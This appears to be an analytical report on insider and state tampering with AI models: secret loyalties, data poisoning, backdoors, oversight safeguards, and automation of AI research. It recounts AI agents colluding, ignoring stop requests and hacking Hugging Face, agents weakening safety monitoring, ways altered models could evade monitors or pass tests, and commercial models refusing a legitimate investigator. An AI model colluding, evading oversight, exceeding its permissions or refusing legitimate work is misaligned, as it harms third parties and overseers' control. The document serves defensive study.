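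The calculation overestimates the company's chance of catching the alteration if the reviewers' mistakes are not independent. Six reviewers who all trust the niece, or who all find her data baffling, may catch little more than one would. The February change to Grok shows that even a plain English sentence can get past a reviewer, and a batch of 10,000 training examples is much harder to read.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several safeguards that would stop one person from acting alone:

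| Safeguard | What one person could no longer do alone |
|---|---|
| Approval by at least two people before release | Put a new model or system prompt into use |
| Signed model files, checked while the model runs | Replace the approved model unnoticed |
| Tamper-resistant records of training data | Add or change examples without leaving a trace |
| Logs that cover everyone, including executives | Overrule a check in secret |

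One proposal is to have someone independent confirm that the model in use is the one the company approved. A log should record who approved it, what tests it went through and how the company meant it to behave. For training data, the proposal suggests storage that lets people add files but not alter existing ones, and a record of every filter and edit. If an AI model wrote some of the data, the record should name the model. The proposal also calls for extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, such as companies that hire workers to rate answers.

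Records matter because filtering is unlikely to catch everything. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of planted text, an attacker would need a thousand times as much of it. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that larger amount would still be about 0.0003% of the total. A good record lets investigators find out later who added harmful text, even if the filter missed it and nobody recognised it at the time.

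A Forethought author expects that a company will eventually fail to stop the most dangerous attacks if it audits its models and prevents swaps but keeps no secure record of its data. The author thinks companies will more likely than not keep such records by the time those attacks become possible, because AI will have made the engineering easier.

These safeguards are expensive, which is one reason companies don't already have all of them. A complete record of training would include the weights before and after every step, and Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a major bottleneck. Dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams would stop any one insider from understanding all the filters, but it would also slow the work down. It could even leave only a few senior people who understand the whole system, and an attacker among them would need less help than before.

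### What Anthropic has adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures in *Activating ASL3 protections*, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights and stricter management of changes. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that the company applies to its more dangerous models. The measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights, but several, such as two-party authorisation, would also hinder someone who wanted to alter a model.

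But that month Anthropic also narrowed the standard. It amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the people best placed to alter a model.

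Anthropic did have plans to defend against them. In October 2024 it had listed a programme against insider threats, temporary rather than permanent access to weights, and mandatory code review. It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait to expose anyone who went looking for them. The company called these plans non-binding, and the exclusion means it could meet its own standard without showing that the plans would stop a determined member of staff.

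Anthropic has since set out a more demanding standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that by the time AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, every developer should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying a model without permission. Anthropic expects this to require controls on all employees, "up to and including the company's CEO". It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, because a careful company might fall behind less careful ones.

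In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The company describes the roadmap's targets as public goals rather than firm commitments. Comprehensive records would be a real obstacle to an executive acting in secret, if the executive couldn't edit them or decide who reads them.

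Anthropic has also built a prototype that runs on the systems serving its customers and checks whether its models' answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers might one day modify the company's models after training, to sabotage it or to use the models for their own ends. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. A working version would largely close the route that Forethought worries about most, though it couldn't show that nobody had tampered with the approved weights.

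Anthropic has stopped routinely running a different check, which reviewed whether a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards fitted Claude's constitution. It stopped because the review found nothing that existing procedures weren't already catching. A later run on a sample of training data also flagged nothing. These results are mildly reassuring about crude tampering. However, the review covered serious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect, so it would not have flagged a thousand friendly remarks about ginger biscuits.

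The July policy also lets staff who witness a suspected breach report it anonymously and choose between more than one recipient, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. At least 200 employees will receive the company's full risk reports on its models. Such a policy would have given Frederic Whitehurst, who spent years writing letters about the FBI's laboratory, more people to report to. Still, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust have to approve it only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how much risk other companies are already creating.

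### Intruders who did not reach the weights

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI-based cybersecurity, tested some of these defences and said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had first tried for several days and failed. The agents then found flaws in business software from outside suppliers and reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages.

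Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact details. It said the intruders had not reached its source code or model weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude either. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Infobae points out that the intruders still had time to read salaries and transcripts.

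Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But if Anthropic has correctly described what Cathedral reached, the intrusion is modest evidence that Anthropic keeps its models separate from its ordinary office systems, though not that the models would withstand a longer attack or one by a state. Salary records and private messages could help an intelligence service decide which employees to approach.

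Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that closely guards its models and one that pays salaries and sells licences using the same software as an ordinary business. On this account, all the recent intruders got only into the second. But Infobae also reports that in July 2026 three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI. Code affects a model much more directly than a salary list does, as OpenAI's reversed reward showed. However, being able to read code does not mean being able to change it, and Infobae does not suggest that Hacktron altered anything.

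Approval rules also help against an intruder who steals an employee's account. The intruder gains only that employee's permissions, so if every change needs a second person's approval, the intruder has to steal that person's account too or deceive them, just as a dishonest employee would.

### Outside auditors

A company's executives can overrule an outsider less easily than an employee. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Both deadlines rest on voluntary commitments.

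The protection auditors provide will depend on whether those standards cover secret changes to models and on what the auditors can see. An auditor with access to training records and release logs could check whether a second person examined each change. An auditor who saw only written procedures at xAI in May 2025 would have learned that the company had a review process for prompts, but not whether employees followed it. Anthropic planned to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including what access they need and who should pay them.

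## Whether automated AI research removes the need for accomplices

A rule that two people must approve each change protects a model only while two people are involved. AI companies are handing more and more of their work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The companies hope to automate AI research too, so that AI systems build and improve other AI systems. An executive who could give a whole training project to agents might be able to change a model's goals without telling anyone.

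### From a staff of hundreds to one executive

Davidson and colleagues start with the technical work, which an executive could hand over to AI agents once the agents are good enough at AI research. The bakery owner's niece needed processors, expertise in several fields and colleagues who didn't ask questions. A chief executive already controls the processors, and capable agents could provide the expertise and take the place of the colleagues.

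Automation would also mean that fewer people see how the model is made. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to replace engineers with AI, so an attacker wouldn't have to remove the people who might notice tampering, such as an engineer who might have asked why ten thousand training examples mention the same unrelated topic.

A few people may then end up controlling the agents. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict their most capable models, because such models could help with hacking or weapons. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access, perhaps citing productivity, and employees would struggle to prevent this. In one of their fictional scenarios, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project in 2030 and gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He then orders them to make every future system secretly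 loyal to him.

Once an actor has altered one model, that model can help alter its successors. A new model does not inherit a hidden goal automatically, unlike each new version of Thompson's compiler, which inherited his trick. But the old model can install the goal again if it prepares the new model's data and runs its training.

An AI workforce could help install a secret loyalty without being secretly loyal itself. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff also want ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. Putting a secret loyalty into the next model may be unethical but legal, so the AI engineers do it when told.

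The argument that automated AI research removes the need for accomplices fails if AI agents can't do the work, if enough people stay to watch the agents, if nobody can direct the agents alone, or if the agents refuse.

### How much of the work AI already does

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety problems, collected the figures companies publish about their use of agents. By "handoff" they mean a company's gradual delegation of all its AI research to agents, including reviews and decisions. They worry mainly about agents that pursue harmful goals of their own, but the figures also give an idea of how many people a dishonest executive would have to get past.

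| Company | What it measured | Figures for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code that Claude wrote | over 90% in November |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | about 30,000 in August |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work for each day of human work | under 1 in June, 3.1 by September, 5.7 by November |

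The August figures come from Anthropic's September report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI published its own first report that month, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises it.

Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general request while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic calculated the share of work Claude leads from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own prototype index, so the steep rise in that share is more informative than the exact percentage. People were still involved in every area the company measured.

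These figures don't show that fewer people are watching. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so the company gained potential witnesses while Claude was taking over the coding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's recorded human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. But a survey in the same report hints at how staffing could change. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

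Companies also have a reason to remove the last few people from the process. Suppose people do a share *h* of the work, and agents do the rest *s* times as fast as people would. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law then gives

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people keep 10% of the work and agents do the other 90% almost instantly, research goes about ten times as fast. Cutting the human share to 5% raises that to twenty times. The remaining human tasks therefore slow a company the most, and many of them are reviews. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that automates review would go faster but lose the reviewer who might have noticed a harmful change.

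### One transcript in a million

Pistillo and colleagues say in their summary that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity, but in the main text they calculate a share of about 0.0001% or less for Anthropic. That share can be worked out from the company's published numbers.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) each week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every 1,000, as Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) confirms. The weekly total is therefore between

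100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million

and the share that people review is between

50 / 100 million = 0.00005% and 50 / 50 million = 0.0001%

That is one transcript in every one to two million. The 0.01% in the summary is an upper limit that covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic. By the same report's estimate, between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding agents' work at OpenAI went to a person for review. Anthropic's share was at most a hundredth of that limit.

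People couldn't read all the transcripts. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees each read ten an hour for a 40-hour week, they would get through about 2.1 million, or 2% to 4% of the total.

However, the calculation counts only the transcripts that monitors pass to human safety reviewers. It leaves out engineers who read their own agents' work. They probably do a lot of this, since Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Such supervision can catch an agent's mistakes, but it does little about a dishonest supervisor, because the person reading the transcript also gave the order.

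On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action before an AI agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. But an agent that does exactly what an executive has asked may not appear to be misbehaving.

Whether checking can keep up also depends on how much AI labour companies devote to it. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Even so, safety work seems to be getting much less of the new AI labour than capability work.

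### The decisions people still make

Agents have taken over more of the research work than of the decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to release a model. Similarly, agents rarely do any high-level planning, according to OpenAI's September report. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which ones.

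This gives some protection against a rogue agent or a junior engineer, but much less against an executive, because chief executives and chief scientists are among the people who make these decisions. The people Davidson and colleagues worry about most would be the last ones left in the process.

In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction. An attacker would want to do that anyway, so agents could make accomplices unnecessary long before they can run a research programme by themselves.

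A committee is a better safeguard than a single executive, because an executive on a committee has to convince or deceive the other members. But the members may rely on AI agents to prepare their options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, the trial suggests that an altered model could help to get its altered successor approved.

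Nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers behind these monitors catch problems. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security already does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that its staff check.

### What agents still do badly

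Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to try. Agents are much better at engineering than at research.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer them, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their more ambitious ideas because of poor data and persisted with unpromising ones. An agent reviewing its own work on one paper mostly rated it "weak reject", while the human experts rejected it outright.

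How much an AI agent's poor judgement hinders a lone attacker depends on the change the attacker wants. Installing a narrow backdoor, such as one that makes a model recommend biscuits for a picnic of exactly eleven people, doesn't require the agent to invent anything, so poor judgement is a much smaller obstacle. Installing a broad, lasting loyalty in a frontier model would probably take new methods as well as good judgement about which experimental results to trust.

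Agents' lenient reviews of their own work would also be a particular problem for someone working in secret. The niece might ask her agents whether the loyalty had survived the April training and get a confident but mistaken yes. Unlike an honest researcher, she couldn't show the results to a colleague.

OpenAI's measurements suggest that agents still need supervision on many research tasks. Between March and October, the agents' estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring a training run but only 35% for launching one.

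Suppose an alteration takes five of the longer tasks, and success on each is independent of the others. Agents working alone would complete all five about 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005). With three attempts at each task, this would rise to about 20%, but only if somebody could tell which attempts had failed. So at present, agents probably help a skilled engineer more than an executive who can't judge their work. Such an executive may still need a human expert as an accomplice.

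A barrier that depends on agents' poor judgement may not last long. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR credited much of the increase to AI, so agents can evidently speed up research a great deal without being good at its open-ended parts. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

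### Whether AI workers can refuse

Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because people in many parts of society were so dissatisfied with its rule. Sufficiently capable AI might replace the people whose cooperation such a government needs.

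In its constitution for Claude (2026), Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and employees, and worries that replacing them with AI could remove an important check. It wants Claude to act as a similar check by refusing to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues recommend a more specific rule, under which AI systems that do research would refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security.

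If such rules worked, agents could be a greater obstacle than the people they replaced. An executive with 5,300 employees can look for an engineer willing to go along with a plan, but if a model reliably refuses, every copy of it will refuse. An agent also has no income or career that the executive could threaten.

But refusal depends on recognising what the request is for. A human data team may not realise that it is helping to install a loyalty, and an agent that sees only a small part of the job may be even less likely to notice.

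Refusal is also a product of training, so whoever controls the training can remove it. Companies already keep versions of their models that lack safeguards, which they use for testing, and removing safeguards is one of the easier changes to make. Agents' refusals are therefore a weak defence against an executive who can get such a version without anyone's help.

An engineer who refuses to help still knows about the plan and may tell somebody, whereas an AI agent that refuses may have no memory of the request once the session ends. Unless the company keeps a record of the request and someone other than the attacker reads it, the refusal delays the attacker by only a few minutes.

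In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A company can hardly rely on such agents to refuse a dishonest instruction.

### Why copies of one model are not independent witnesses

If fifty people each have an independent 5% chance of exposing a plan, it stays secret only about 8% of the time. That calculation doesn't hold for fifty copies of one model, even if each copy also has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, because their chances aren't independent.

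Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so if one misses a problem in a batch of training data, the others will probably miss it for the same reason. Two engineers looking at the same batch, by contrast, may have different knowledge, friends and consciences. The copies are not perfectly alike, though, because they have been shown different things and their answers vary somewhat by chance.

A simple way to represent this is to suppose that all *n* copies act as one with probability *c*, and act independently the rest of the time. If each has a probability *p* of exposing the plan, it stays secret with probability

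*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, the results are as follows:

| Chance that all copies act as one | Plan stays secret from 50 copies | Plan stays secret from 30,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 51% | 48% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

The values of *c* are only illustrative, but they show that the number of agents matters little when the agents are alike. If the copies all act the same way 90% of the time, 30,000 of them are hardly better than 50.

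The risk is greater if the attacker has already altered the model. An attacker who needs the help of fifty engineers must risk approaching each one, whereas a single change to a model's weights affects every copy the company runs from those weights. The change may also affect the AI monitors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, and this is most likely when both are the same model.

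A company could make its checks more independent by using models from other developers as monitors. An attacker would then have to alter several companies' models, or find an attack that all of them miss. The models would still share some weaknesses, since developers train them on much of the same web text.

The warnings would also have to reach someone other than the executive they concern. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about the same access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. If the monitors' warnings went directly to those evaluators, an executive would find it much harder to suppress them.

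## How much damage a compromised system could cause

The risk depends on how much damage a compromised model could do, as well as on how hard it is to change the model's goals. If the bakery owner's niece succeeded completely, people would buy a few more ginger biscuits, but an intelligence service that used much the same technique on a model that writes software for banks might do enormous harm.

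### What the damage depends on

Six factors largely determine the damage: how many copies of the model run, what they have permission to do, how alike their failures are, how long the change goes unnoticed, whether later models inherit it, and whether anyone can reverse its effects. When harm builds up gradually, most of these fit into a rough formula:

damage ≈ *n* × *f* × *h* × *t* + *r*

Here *n* is the number of tasks the model does each day, *f* is the share of tasks in which the altered behaviour appears, *h* is the average harm each time it appears, *t* is the number of days the harm continues, and *r* is the cost of repairing the damage afterwards. Running more copies raises *n*. Wider permissions raise *h*, because an agent that can move money can do more harm in one step than a chatbot that can only recommend moving it. If later models inherit the change, *t* may cover several generations.

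The formula doesn't account for how similar the failures are, which determines whether the total harm is just the sum of the individual harms. If a hundred power stations fail on a hundred different days, engineers can repair them one by one, but if they all fail on the same evening, the country has no electricity.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. That is a strong assumption, but Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working at once on its own research in August 2026.

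### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. A bug in the company's own checking program had let the file through. The computers crashed, and many could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks depended on many of them. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

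CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it took about ten days to get nearly all the affected machines running again, because people had to repair many of them by hand.

This was an accident in ordinary software, with no attacker and no altered goal. It is good evidence of how widely the damage from one fault can spread, since one supplier's mistake stopped work in thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations. It doesn't help much in judging how long a hidden change would last, because people notice a crashed computer within minutes, whereas an altered model could go on doing its job well.

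Unlike CrowdStrike, an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once, without having to repair millions of machines. But it can't withdraw the work the model has already done.

### A coding agent in 2028

Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a hypothetical attack set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence operatives steal the credentials of several engineers at an AI company and get harmful material into the training of its coding agent. The finished agent works normally, except that it adds subtle flaws to American software at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code.

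Millions of engineers use the agent, and the operatives exploit the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial systems. Researchers at the AI company discover the alteration nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the flawed code, so companies and the government have to rewrite years of software.

The first assumption, that AI writes nearly all code, already looks reasonable, since Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code. The scenario is less consistent about who supplies the agents, because it begins with a handful of agents sharing the work and ends with one having written almost everything. If five suppliers shared the 95% equally, the compromised agent would have written 19% of new code.

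Limiting the share of components that come from a compromised agent would help less than it seems to, because programs are built from many parts. Suppose a bank's system contains 20 new components, and each independently has a 19% chance of coming from the compromised agent. The chance that at least one does is 98.5% (1 − 0.81²⁰ ≈ 0.985). The bank would have fewer bad components to replace, but it would still have to look for them.

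The length of time matters for the clean-up as well as for the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes ten million changes to software each day and plants a flaw in one of every 10,000:

| Discovered after | Planted flaws | Changes under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14,000 | 140 million |
| Nine months | 270,000 | 2.7 billion |

The amount of repair work depends mostly on the last column. An attacker who plants fewer flaws does less direct harm but leaves just as much code to check.

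The scenario also assumes that defenders can't find the flaws, either during the nine months or after the discovery. This is its most doubtful assumption, because AI is also getting better at finding flaws. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic judged Mythos 5 a significant advance in hacking ability and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, before releasing the model more widely. If another company's model could recognise the planted flaws, the owners could repair their software instead of rewriting it. But the attackers would be searching too, and would know roughly what to look for.

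Finally, the agent has to do exactly what the operatives want. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this would take much more planted material than a backdoor that produces gibberish. But the operatives would not need a broad secret loyalty, only a backdoor in a system with enough users and permissions.

### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

The coding agents in that scenario each do harm separately. In July 2026, a real incident showed what many agents can do together.

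OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, and each was supposed to work alone. Some exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave one another messages. They then looked for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, to search for clues. Most of the agents responsible ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

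METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help their peers.

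The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had done work that could be traced back to that agent.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

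The damage was still limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also gained nothing. Many were attacking Hugging Face days after they had everything they needed, because they wrongly believed the test's grader would check how they had found their answers.

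Nobody had altered these agents' goals to make them serve a hidden principal, so the incident can't show how easy that would be. It weakens the hope that some copies of a model would hold back while others did harm. But the 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board and stayed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

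OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents' adoption of one another's goals among the causes of the incident. If unaltered agents take up a goal from messages, an attacker might need to change only a few copies, which could then recruit the rest. But the agents in the incident also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

The incident also suggests that noticing part of a change may not be enough to stop it. Several people saw part of the problem, but those who could have stopped it did not understand what it meant. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to similar activity, but those on duty advised that the test need not stop. In early July, the company repaired the system that the agents had been using, which happened to erase their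 messages, but the agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Deleting a compromised model may therefore not stop the damage it started, because a model with different weights can use what it left behind.

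### Military systems with a secret loyalty

Joint action matters most in the scenario Davidson and colleagues worry about, in which military AI systems are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The loyalty starts in an AI company's internal systems and passes from one generation to the next, until loyal models design or run the army's drones and robots. These behave properly until the person they are loyal to orders them to seize power.

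The loyalty may do nearly all its damage in one day after years of doing none, so the formula for gradual harm doesn't fit this case. Discovering the loyalty before that day prevents the whole loss, but until then there is no harm to notice.

A coup of this kind could happen only if the armed forces relied on machines that can act without human soldiers, and if the models' loyalty survived each new generation and went undetected in the army's tests. Davidson and colleagues argue that the tests may come too late, because a model that is already loyal when the army buys it can try hard to pass them. They expect militaries to be cautious about autonomous weapons, but think competition with rivals, or a war, could overcome that caution.

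Another assumption is that one AI company is far ahead of the rest. That company might then be both the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation with the expertise to check it. If several companies were equally capable, the army could have one examine another's work.

The scenario does not require a fully automated army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. One of their variants involves no robot soldiers. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The shared adviser helps the plotters because officers with different advisers would hear different things and might start asking questions.

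The damage would also be unusually hard to reverse, because anyone who had used the system to take power would control both the machines and the people with authority to switch them off. Nobody was trying to stop CrowdStrike when it withdrew its faulty file.

### When a catastrophe becomes possible

Banerjee thinks that a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe once it had any one of three abilities:

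| Ability | How it could lead to catastrophe | Banerjee's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | The model passes its loyalty to its successors | Likely to come first |
| Superhuman persuasion | The model convinces its overseers that it has no secret loyalty, or that the loyalty is acceptable | Fairly speculative |
| Control of robots or other physical systems | The principal gains physical force | Not speculative, but possibly a long way off |

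In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Davidson set nearly the same threshold, arguing that data poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. He thought tests of a model's behaviour could probably still catch a secret loyalty at that time, but that this might change as models became better at keeping secrets.

Both of them mean catastrophe in a strong sense, such as a small group taking control of a country. A model could do severe damage well before it could cause a catastrophe of that kind. The coding agent of 2028 needs only the skills of a good software engineer and a very large number of users to do such damage. Banerjee's list also omits hacking, although Davidson and colleagues count it among the abilities that would help most in a coup, and the agents at Hugging Face were already quite good at it.

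### What the risk reports say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). A secretly altered model is both malicious use and a malfunction, because somebody intends the harm but everyone else sees a malfunction. The report finds that safeguards make failures rarer but remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it identifies agents as a particular concern because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm.

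Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 considers eight ways the model could cause serious harm, according to a review by METR (2026). They include leaving flaws in code for later models to exploit, poisoning successors' training data and undermining decisions in major governments. The report is about models that go wrong by themselves, but a model that somebody had altered could cause harm in the same ways. Anthropic expects that backdoors from deliberate data poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch", as quoted by NDTV.

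Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, explains that the company's separate arguments still pointed to a very low risk, and that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. The August report breaks risk down in a way that is useful here:

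risk = probability × harm if it happens × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting method but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He is particularly sceptical that Anthropic would notice a problem in time. In one set of tests, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident.

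The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes a smaller case, in which a few contractors got unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic, which contained it within 90 minutes. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the problem, so a faster fix would barely have shortened it.

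Banerjee and Davidson both expect the worst dangers to come from more capable models, so a low rating for today's models doesn't contradict them. OpenAI had just had the more serious incident. It called the incident a "warning shot" and expected other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon.

### What limits the damage, and when it fails

Davidson and colleagues recommend that the military buy AI from several competing suppliers. Whether this works depends on how much of the system an attacker needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the whole army is compromised. With five suppliers providing equal shares, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.9%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 41%.

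Using several suppliers therefore protects very well against a coup that requires most of the army, but it could be harmful if a fifth is enough. The uncompromised four-fifths would then have to be able to stop the rest quickly. This protection also fails if the suppliers build on the same model or software, or if one attacker compromises all of them.

Models from different suppliers can also check one another. Banerjee suggests giving the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and having each verify the others' work. This works only while the companies' models are about equally capable, because a much weaker model may not understand what it is checking. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

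Having a second supplier also helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days.

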